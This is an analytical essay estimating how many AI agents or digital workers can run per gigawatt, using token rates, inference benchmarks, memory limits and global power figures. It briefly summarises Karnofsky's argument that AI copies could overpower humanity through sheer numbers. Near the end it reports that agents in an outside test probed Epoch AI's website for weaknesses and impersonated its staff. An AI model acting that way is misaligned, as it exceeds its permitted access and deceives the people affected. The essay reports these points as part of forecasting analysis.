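Milkweed's *Compute as People* used prices instead of token counts. In METR's study, about $80 of model use matched roughly 13 hours of human labour, or $6 an hour. The paper took this to be half the hourly cost of an H100 on Amazon's cloud service, so an H100 would do an hour of expert work in half an hour. Nvidia's installed chips equalled about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, and could do 8 million hours of work every hour at that rate. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would run 1 million workers at once.

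Milkweed compares the 8 million with about 1 billion knowledge workers and concludes that the world's chips could replace around 1% of them. Adjusting for people's working hours raises the share to about 3.4%.

The hourly price of an H100 matters more. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that OpenAI spent $5.4 billion in 2024 on an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about $2.50 an hour for each. At that price, $6 buys 2.4 hours instead of half an hour, and a gigawatt runs about 200,000 workers instead of a million. The true number of workers may be higher, because the $6 customers pay for the model also covers the developer's other costs and any profit.

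In March 2026, Bojie Li (2026), in *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, estimated the world's capacity in three ways. Li defined a digital employee as an AI agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. The world's AI companies earned about $90 billion a year, which at the prices of leading models would pay for about 8 million such employees. The second method counted chips. Of about 6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, Li assumed that 60% were available for inference. A server with eight of them produces up to 3,000 tokens a second, or 1,500 if half the capacity is held back for busy periods, which is enough for 15 employees:

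3.6 million chips ÷ 8 × 15 = 6.8 million digital employees

The third method divided 10 gigawatts, Li's figure for the power available to run language models, by 650 watts per employee, which gave 15.4 million employees.

The first two results are close, but they use different units. In the revenue method, each employee is paid for 40 hours a week, while the chip method counts employees working at the same time. If the chips ran around the clock, the 6.8 million would be equivalent to about 28 million employees working 40 hours a week. Revenue also depends on customer demand, so it is a poor measure of what the hardware could do.

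The 650 watts implies about 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At the 2 kilowatts used for the other estimates, Li's method gives about 940,000 employees per gigawatt. This is lower than Epoch AI's 2.4 million because Li expects fewer tokens from each chip, about 190 a second against Epoch AI's 460. Their estimates of the tokens in a working day are similar, at 2.9 million for Li and 2.7 million for Epoch AI.

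That agreement is probably a coincidence. Epoch AI's figure comes from comparing models with people on the same tasks, while Li's is the speed at which leading models wrote in early 2026. Li's digital employee is an agent that never pauses, which is closer to the unit in Epoch AI's October 2026 projection of hundreds of millions of agents. Li says that such an agent may do the work of 10 to 100 people when writing code or documents, but less than one person's work when using ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

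*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* offers another estimate, based on what companies pay for agents that do analysts' work. Its central values are 12 million tokens per eight-hour day at $1.40 per million, or about $17. It assumes that 60% of this pays for delivering the service, that electricity makes up 12% of the delivery cost, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 6 cents:

$16.80 × 0.60 × 0.12 ÷ $0.06 = 20 kilowatt-hours per working day

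A gigawatt supplies 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough for 1.2 million working days, or about 400,000 workers at any one moment.

| Estimate | What matches a person's work | Workers active at once, per gigawatt | Power per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.7 million tokens written in 8 hours | 2.4 million | 410 W |
| Milkweed | Half an H100-hour per hour | 1.0 million | 1.0 kW |
| Li | 100 tokens written per second | 940,000 | 1.1 kW |
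| *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* | 12 million tokens read or written in 8 hours | 400,000 | 2.5 kW |

All four estimates are within a factor of six of each other, a much narrower range than that of the neuroscience estimates. But Epoch AI and Milkweed both rely on METR's tasks, and the other two also assume work that suits current models, such as programming and financial analysis.

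The fourth estimate has also changed a great deal, because its author lowered the assumed number of tokens per working day from about 140 million to around 10 million. The author did this after a reader pointed out SemiAnalysis' data on how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was being used for real work. The author still allows for tens or hundreds of millions if AI moves on to work that needs more context or judgment.

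### How much a token is worth

Token counts are hard to compare unless they cover the same kind of token. Milkweed cites an evaluation in which agents spent eight hours on AI research problems. On average they read 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. That is about 750 words read per second, far beyond any person, but much of it was probably the same text again, because an agent typically rereads its record at each step. Chips can store the results of earlier reading, so repeats take little computation. The 12 million tokens in the fourth estimate are mostly repeats of this kind, while Epoch AI's 2.7 million are tokens the model writes, so dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by 12 million would give a meaningless number of workers.

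In the same evaluation, the agents wrote about 17 tokens a second, only twice the speed of human thought. But that rate is measured over eight hours of the agents' own time, in which they may have done more or less work than a person does in eight hours.

Failures also affect the exchange rate. METR often reports results for tasks that a model completes half the time, and *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests counting tokens per accepted result instead of per attempt. If every success required two attempts of equal length, the number of workers would halve. The token counts also leave out the time someone would have to spend checking the results.

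Research on how quickly people take in and express information provides a check on the human side of the exchange. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of many activities and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. An expert typist produces 10 characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable:

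2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar figure. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a record-holder who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. The rate is 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 7 for playing Tetris at a top level, and 28 to 45 for reading.

A token of English is about 3.75 characters by the same reckoning, so it carries about 3.75 bits. Ten bits a second is about 2.7 tokens a second, or 77,000 in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 77,000 gives about 250 million workers, close to the top of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI's rate of 380 words a minute is about 32 bits a second, which is three times the typist's rate but within the range for reading.

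*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits a second contested and cites a measurement of 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages. Zheng and Meister include the same measurement in their table, but their own calculation from letters gives only 13 bits a second for an English narrator. Nearly all of their measurements fall between 5 and 50 bits a second, or about 1 to 13 tokens a second, so the human side of the exchange rate is known to within about a factor of ten.

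This rate measures only behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second, given the actions available. A chess player who thinks for a minute and picks one of 32 moves expresses 5 bits in that minute, however much thought went into the choice. GPT-5's tokens, by contrast, include its working as well as its answer. On METR's tasks it wrote the equivalent of roughly 100 to 1,000 bits of text for each second of human work, 10 to 100 times Zheng and Meister's rate for a person. The gap could mean that GPT-5 works wastefully, or that the person's brain was doing a great deal that never appeared in the typing. Zheng and Meister consider it unexplained why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce 10 bits a second.

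The task-based rate is the better of Epoch AI's two because it compares finished work and doesn't depend on the assumption that thoughts are made of words. However, it applies poorly to some other kinds of work, such as translation, which takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens.

### What a training cluster can run

Another common argument is that once a company has trained a model, it can use the same computers to run copies of it. A short calculation gives the number of copies.

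Suppose a model has N weights and a cluster of chips trains it on D tokens in t seconds. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token: 2 to process the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the weight. The cluster must therefore deliver 6ND ÷ t FLOP/s. Writing a token with the finished model takes 2N FLOP. If the cluster computes as efficiently when running the model as when training it, then

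tokens per second = (6ND ÷ t) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ t

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much computation per token, but training it in the same time would also have required a cluster ten times as large. A cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) can generate 5.8 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, slightly faster than human thought, that is about 580,000 copies.

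The number of copies per gigawatt depends on the model's size. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 12,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, drawing 23 megawatts. The 580,000 copies that this cluster could run come to 25 million per gigawatt. A model with 4 trillion weights would need ten times the power for the same number of copies, or 2.5 million per gigawatt. Readers can therefore infer little about power from a claim that a company could run half a million copies on its training cluster, unless the claim also gives the cluster's size.

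Forecasters who apply the formula to future models must also assume how training will grow. A common rule is to increase the number of weights and the number of training tokens each in proportion to the square root of total computation. With 10,000 times the computation and the same training time, D would rise 100-fold and the cluster could run 58 million copies. If developers kept the number of weights constant and put all the extra computation into more tokens, the cluster could run 5.8 billion copies. The formula also assumes training on a fixed body of text. Newer models learn partly by attempting tasks, and Dean expected such later stages to use 95% of training computation by the end of 2027. Because the model must generate its attempts during training, the ratio of 3 no longer holds.

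### Why real serving falls short

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes inference is as efficient as training. Large training runs achieve about 40% utilisation, while Epoch AI's central figure for inference is about 12%. Using the inference figure reduces the count from 580,000 copies to about 170,000. Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30% gives 73,000 to 430,000 copies. Using fewer bits for inference than for training would increase these counts by a factor of two or more.

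Each worker may also need more than ten tokens a second. At the 94 tokens a second implied by Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers, the same cluster could run only about 18,000 workers at 12% utilisation. Reading also takes computation. If each copy read 58 tokens for every one it wrote, like the agents in the evaluation Milkweed cites, and the chips had to process all of that text afresh, the number of copies would fall by a factor of 59. Storing results for reuse avoids most of this processing but takes up memory.

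Dean calculated how many copies of a future model with 10 trillion weights would fit in the memory of 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model's weights would take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each, and after a reserve for other uses, about 11 terabytes would remain for records of conversations. If the records averaged 20,000 tokens, each chip could hold 440 at once, so the 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If the records were ten times as long, the chips would have room for only 44,000 copies.

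Dean also calculated the opposite extreme, with the model spread over ten chips and serving only ten conversations. The copies would write 1,350 tokens a second, about 160 times the speed of human thought, but the 1,000 chips could run only 1,000 of them:

440,000 copies × 45 tokens per second = 20 million tokens per second

1,000 copies × 1,350 tokens per second = 1.35 million tokens per second

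Running the copies 30 times as fast therefore costs almost 15 times as much per token. The convention of counting one mind at ten times human speed as ten minds is reasonable at moderate speeds, but near the maximum speed it understates how much hardware a fast mind needs.

### How forecasts use the counts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used a version of the training argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity through numbers. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run:

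10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used for training could therefore run 300 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky compares to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The calculation doesn't use token counts. Its figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per copy comes from a report that based its forecasts on estimates of the brain's computation. Karnofsky chose a value ten times lower than the report's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, which would give 30 million copies.

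Karnofsky also doesn't state how much power the minds would need. At 40% utilisation, a gigawatt of H100s would run 2 million minds at 10^14 FLOP/s each, so 300 million would need about 150 gigawatts, more than three times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2024. Karnofsky was writing about 2036, when chips should be more efficient, but his figure of 300 million still depends on a vast amount of hardware as well as a low estimate of the brain's computation.

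Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI surpasses human researchers within three years. The forecast projects that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company will use 6% of its computing capacity to run 600,000 AI researchers at 430 tokens a second. That is 51 times human thinking speed, so they would count as about 31 million human-speed minds. Dean's summary instead gives about a million copies writing 500 words a second, which together would produce 2.6 times as many tokens as the 600,000.

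The company in the forecast uses about 10 gigawatts, and 6% of that is 0.6 gigawatts, so the 600,000 copies would come to about 50 million human-speed minds per gigawatt. Epoch AI's thinking-speed rate gives about 28 million per gigawatt for OpenAI's chips in 2025, so Dean's figure is not extreme by comparison. Both figures are high because they count minds by how fast they write. Epoch AI's estimate would be about 4.6 million workers per gigawatt if a worker needed 94 tokens a second. Dean also assumes that better algorithms will have shrunk the best model to 2 trillion weights, and that the company will have designed its own chips with AI's help.

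Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described the likely result of AI progress as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the clusters expected by about 2027. At 10 to 100 times Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, even one million instances would need 84 million to 840 million tokens a second. By the formula, a cluster that could run them and had trained its model in 90 days must have trained it on 220 trillion to 2,200 trillion tokens, about 15 to 150 times as many as in the earlier example. Amodei's numbers therefore require far more than 15 trillion training tokens, a training run shorter than 90 days, or a model that takes less compute to run than the one the cluster trained. He adds that the response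 time of the physical world, or of the software the instances use, may limit their speed.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds it odd to assume that a company would devote its training cluster to running copies, and points out that cloud companies use most of their computing capacity to serve customers. Copies working as AI researchers would also need computers for their experiments, and running copies on the whole cluster would leave none. Dean therefore gives 35% of the company's capacity to experiments and only 6% to running the researchers, because more researchers would leave too little for experiments.

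Other forecasts depend mostly on falling costs. Milkweed assumed that inference would become at least ten times cheaper each year, so the number of digital workers the world's chips could run would rise from 1% of the number of human knowledge workers in 2025 to 100% in 2027. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. But a lower price for the same ability increases the number of digital workers only if people keep using models of that ability. Li expects companies to spend the savings on more capable models until about 2028, which would keep the number of digital employees per chip constant.

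Li projects that the number of digital employees will grow from 6.8 million in 2026 to 72 billion in 2035. The projection includes 60 times as many chips and a 52-fold improvement in model efficiency. Multiplying 6.8 million by both gives 21 billion. The remaining factor of 3.4 would have to come from elsewhere, such as faster chips or higher utilisation, which Li expects to rise from 50% to more than 80%.

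## Measured numbers of AI agents per megawatt

The work-equivalent counts above depend on assumptions about how well chips perform when they serve customers. In 2026 two companies began to test this directly by measuring how many AI agents a set of chips can serve at once. An agent is one continuously running session of a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by searching a company's code, editing it and running tests. The number of agents served doesn't measure how much work each one gets done.

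### Replayed coding sessions

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced the first of these benchmarks in June. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, recorded AI agents as they fixed problems in public software projects, and it replays the recordings to the chips under test. A session can run to 200 turns. On each turn the model processes the session so far and writes output, usually a short command or edit. The input for a turn ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and averages 27,000. Artificial Analysis keeps the test sessions private so that manufacturers can't tune their systems to them.

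A server can nearly always take on another agent by making the others slower. Artificial Analysis therefore sets targets for speed and waiting time, then finds the largest number of agents a system can serve while meeting them. It based the targets on the speeds commercial services offer. The table gives the targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from China, and compares them with Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, 8.4 tokens a second.

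| Tier | Writing speed, tokens per second | Longest wait for the first token | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 seconds | 2.4 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 seconds | 7 |
| 3 | 180 | 3 seconds | 21 |

Three quarters of requests must reach the writing speed, and 95% must start within the time allowed. The test raises the number of agents in large steps until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the limit. For instance, if a server meets the targets with 8 agents and fails with 16, the next trial uses 12. The test counts only periods in which every agent has been active for at least 30 seconds.

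Operators may use the methods they use in commercial service, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. A separate accuracy check stops operators from gaining capacity by making the answers worse.

The first results covered Nvidia and AMD chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, did much better than its older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the fastest tier.

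That comparison favours the newer chips. A system that writes nine times as fast as tier 1 requires has to read the model's weights up to nine times as often, so each reading serves fewer agents. A GB300 rack can spread one copy of the weights over 72 closely linked chips, which read their shares at the same time, while H200s come in much smaller groups. Nvidia also tuned the GB300's software itself, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and AMD's MI355X. Artificial Analysis warns that both may have more room to improve, and it saw better settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro appear almost daily after the model's release.

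Artificial Analysis divides the number of agents by the measured power of the AI chips and their memory, leaving out ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Facility power for the Nvidia chips described earlier is about 2.5 to 2.9 times their rated power, so scaling a result up to a gigawatt facility requires dividing it by at least that much. The correction is larger for a site that must be able to supply the chips' full rated power, because chips often draw less than their rating.

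### AgentX

SemiAnalysis released a second benchmark, AgentX, in August. It replays 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). The replay keeps the length and timing of each request, including the pauses while an agent waits for a tool to finish, but replaces the words with synthetic text. In 44% of the sessions, sub-agents work on parts of the task in parallel.

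These sessions are much heavier than those in AA-AgentPerf. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* gives the median request as 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or about 320 input tokens per output token. SemiAnalysis raises the number of agents step by step and plots total output against each agent's speed. Buyers can then compare systems at whatever speed they need, instead of at set speed tiers.

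In one test, eight B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro had a load of 384 agents, or 48 per chip. Using the facility power estimated earlier for a GB300:

48 agents ÷ (2.7 to 3.1 kilowatts) = 15,500 to 17,800 agents per megawatt

A gigawatt would serve about 15 million to 18 million agents, at around 60 watts each. Counting only the chips' rated power of 1,100 watts each, which is closer to Artificial Analysis's method, would give almost 44,000 agents per megawatt. In a similar test, eight B200s served 196 agents, or 8,400 to 9,800 per megawatt of facility power.

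SemiAnalysis chose which loads to test, and other loads would give different numbers. Some agents were waiting for tools at any given moment, so fewer than 384 may have been writing.

### Why memory is usually the limit

Most of what an agent reads is the stored record of its own session, called the KV cache. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, come from this cache.

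In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled the demands that these records place on memory for Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion weights. Its figures imply about 33 kilobytes of stored context per token, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs 4.2 gigabytes. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, of which the weights take 0.5:

20.2 terabytes ÷ 4.2 gigabytes = 4,800 agents, or 67 per chip

Reading the context limits the number of agents more than storing it does. The model must read all 4.2 gigabytes for each new token, which at 35 tokens a second takes 147 gigabytes a second per agent. The rack's memory can supply at most 576 terabytes a second. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs, it found that systems achieved only about 30% of the peak, partly because of time spent moving data between chips. At that rate, the rack can run about 1,100 agents, or 15 per chip.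 Speculative decoding can roughly triple the number, because each pass through memory then yields several tokens.

Arithmetic matters more when an agent reads new text, such as a long file, but the agent spends most of a session adding small amounts to a long record.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares tests of the B200 and the B300, which has 50% more memory. Eight B300s could hold 43 million tokens of context, almost twice the 22 million that eight B200s could hold, because the weights take the same space on both and all the additional memory is free for context. Although both tests had space for about 112,000 tokens per agent, the B300s had 91% of the input they needed in their own memory, compared with 73% for the B200s, which had to fetch nearly 20% from the server's slower main memory.

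Software can waste this advantage. In a test of another model, MiniMax M3, the software divided the stored context among four groups of chips, each of which could use only its own share. When a session returned to the wrong group, the chips had to process up to 300,000 tokens again. Quilici and colleagues report that the system reused 28.8% of its input when it could have reused 96%. Engineers have since made more than 70 improvements to serving software, using AgentX as their test, so some of the measured limits come from software that is still immature.

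Context length changes the count more than the choice of chip does. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could write each second with Kimi K2.6 if every user got at least 35 tokens a second. The estimate was 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 written, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Those chips would need about 9 to 10 gigawatts of facility power. At 35 tokens a second per agent, that works out to roughly 60 million agents per gigawatt with the shortest input and 1.5 million with the longest.

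The last figure is about a tenth of AgentX's B300 result, although the context lengths are similar. Epoch AI's calculation assumes the chips process all of the input from scratch, whereas the chips in AgentX reuse earlier computation for most of it. The models also differ, and the agents in AgentX pause while waiting for tools.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

Epoch AI used benchmarks of this kind to estimate how many agents the coming supply of chips could run (summarised in Jason Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). AI chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI therefore took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build with it, and multiplied that by the number of agents one GB300 can run.

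Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 million to 171 million agents running at once with the most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, a figure that Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as the upper bound.

Converting these totals to agents per gigawatt requires a number of chips, and Epoch AI's sales data allow a rough one. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world's total in January 2026. Suppose that it grows 2.6-fold a year for two years, as 8-bit computing capacity did in the year to mid-2026, and that a GB300 counts as 2.3 H100s at 8 bits:

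15 million × 2.6 × 2.6 ÷ 2.3 = about 45 million GB300-equivalents

The estimated 45 million chips would need 120 to 140 gigawatts of facility power, nearly three times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2024. A gigawatt would then run 240,000 to 1.4 million agents on the most capable models, or 14 million to 16 million on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek range works out to 42 agents per chip, close to the 48 in the AgentX test. This match only weakly supports the chip estimate, since Epoch AI may have relied on similar tests.

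| Estimate | Model | Agents per gigawatt | Power per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 8,000 tokens of input | Kimi K2.6 | 56–65 million | 15–18 W |
| Epoch AI, 128,000 tokens of input | Kimi K2.6 | 1.4–1.6 million | 620–710 W |
| Quilici and colleagues, B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.4–9.8 million | 100–120 W |
| Quilici and colleagues, B300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15–18 million | 56–65 W |
| Li and Bye, efficient model | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14–16 million | 64–74 W |
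| Li and Bye, most capable models | Not specified | 0.24–1.4 million | 0.7–4.2 kW |

The same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models. Model size explains only part of this gap. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an open model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, less than twice the 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it also leaves less memory for context and doesn't fit on a single server of eight B200s.

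Some of the difference may come from prices. Developers of the leading models don't publish how their models perform on particular chips, and Epoch AI used the cost of an hour of an agent's work as one of its inputs. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the 33 million to 171 million agents would work 58 billion to 300 billion hours a year, so customers would pay between $9 and $92 an hour. If Epoch AI inferred the hardware needed from such prices, which also cover profit and other costs, the true number of agents could be higher than its estimate.

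Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle, and that there may not be enough demand for so many agents. Their revenue estimate is well above the roughly $1 trillion a year that leading developers would reach by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold each year.

### Growth in agent capacity

Epoch AI has since built an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by how many agents they can serve and accounts for low-precision arithmetic. The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier comes from this index.

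A 2026 article on the Russian site ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, describes the calculation, in which each agent has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones per request. On this measure one GB300 equals eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit throughput is only about 2.3 times as high. A GB300 needs about 1.5 times as much power as an H200, so the gain per megawatt is roughly fivefold, well below the 20-fold gain that Nvidia reports at the fastest tier of AA-AgentPerf.

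Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* calculates this growth by applying the index to all chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 90% interval is 4.2 to 5.1. Computing capacity at 8 bits grew more slowly, so the number of agents per unit of that capacity rose by about 77%. Most of the gain came from Blackwell chips, which made up half of the world's peak computing capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents.

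The index describes what hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, to serve 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300.

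Nvidia reports a far higher figure for Vera Rubin, up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on AgentX. Nvidia measured this itself, at 160 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. A ratio measured near the older system's top speed may be very large even if the gain at ordinary speeds is modest, so Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 is a safer basis for a general count.

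### What an agent is worth as a worker

Serving more agents at a lower speed does not necessarily get more work done. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate implied that GPT-5 needed about 94 tokens a second to keep pace with one person on METR's software tasks. If other models need as many, an agent at tier 1 of AA-AgentPerf does a fifth of a person's work in the same time, and one at tier 3 does about 1.9 times as much as a person. Epoch AI's 1.5 million agents per gigawatt, at 35 tokens a second, would match around 560,000 people working at once. These comparisons assume the work is good enough to use, which neither benchmark tests.

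In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. This is strong evidence against counting each agent as a full employee at a research organisation. The agents' work may still have been useful, since a model that falls short of the standard can save a colleague several hours.

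The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark was released, the best agent did so on 2.5%.

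At an acceptance rate of 15.8%, an agent attempts more than six projects for each one that a client would accept. Applying this rate to the most capable models would reduce their range from 240,000–1.4 million agents per gigawatt to 38,000–220,000. But failures are unlikely to be spread evenly across types of work. If an agent did well on most data analysis and badly on nearly all architectural drawings, a company would assign it only the analysis. The reduction would then be smaller for analysis, but adding more agents would not get the drawings done. The index also includes much visual work, so 15.8% is probably too low for the programming tasks that AgentX and AA-AgentPerf replay.

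Failures also raise the energy needed for each completed task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. If it takes the 0.7 to 4.2 kilowatts estimated above for an agent on the most capable models, then

(0.7 to 4.2 kilowatts) × 40 minutes ÷ 0.726 = 0.6 to 3.9 kilowatt-hours per completed task

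Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% of the tasks at roughly 75 minutes each, and at the same power would use about twice as much energy per success. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations, and the power figure is an average over many agents, not a measurement of either model. A person's brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours in an hour of work, but the figure rises to about 9.7 if each working hour is assigned a share of the world's energy use. Counting that share, the agent would use less energy than a person who needed an hour for the task, as long as nobody had to spend much time checking the result.

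How much checking agents need is harder to measure, but companies' token use gives some idea of how many agents people direct today. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. One agent writing 35 tokens a second produces that many in eight hours. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or the daily output of five such agents.

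People may be able to direct many more agents than this, since the figures reflect budgets and habits as well as attention. But if each person could direct only five at a time, keeping 33 million to 171 million agents busy around the clock would take 28 million to 144 million full-time supervisors. Li and Bye cite an estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

Leaving agents unsupervised also has risks. In October 2026, AI agents in a test run by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI found that the agents had not reached any private data. An employer running thousands of agents would need people or other software to catch such behaviour, and the benchmarks don't include the cost of either.

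Agents already replace some human work despite these problems. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. Doing single tasks requires much less of an agent than holding a job, because a person still decides what needs doing and combines the results. Phil Trammell, an economist writing for Epoch AI, argues that this kind of coordination could limit even millions of automated researchers.

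## From one gigawatt to the world's electricity supply

The total number of minds a power supply could run is the number per gigawatt multiplied by the supply's average output in gigawatts. Using capacity instead can mislead. The head of the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). That is more than three times the average output of all of today's power stations, but much of the new capacity will be solar panels, which produce nothing at night.

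Dividing a year's terawatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power. For instance, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 terawatt-hours for the world's data centres in 2025:

485 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours = 0.055 terawatts = 55 gigawatts

### From the largest AI site to the world's grids

The largest AI data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Cooling and conversion losses add a fifth, so the whole site can draw 1.24 gigawatts. Large AI sites use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so New Carlisle probably draws about 0.9 gigawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego. It may not remain the largest for long, since the computing capacity of the largest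 site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with more than twice New Carlisle's present power by 2028.

An estimate of the power used by all AI chips has to start from sales. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, a more recent figure than the 15 million reported in January 2026. OpenAI's disclosures imply about 1.5 kilowatts of facility power for each, or 30 gigawatts of capacity in total, with an average draw of about 21 gigawatts.

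The IEA's projections give a rough check on this. The agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the IEA expects their annual use to rise by about 350 terawatt-hours within four years. Tripling adds twice the starting amount, so they must have started at around 175 terawatt-hours a year, or 20 gigawatts. The two projections come from different IEA reports, so the close match is partly luck.

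Estimates for data centres of all kinds disagree more. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) gives 788 terawatt-hours for 2025, or an average of 90 gigawatts, which is 62% more than the IEA's figure. The IEA also puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 gigawatts, according to TRT Haber. Average use of 90 gigawatts would be three quarters of that capacity, which seems high because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need. But the capacity figure also comes from the IEA, so it isn't an independent check on the two estimates.

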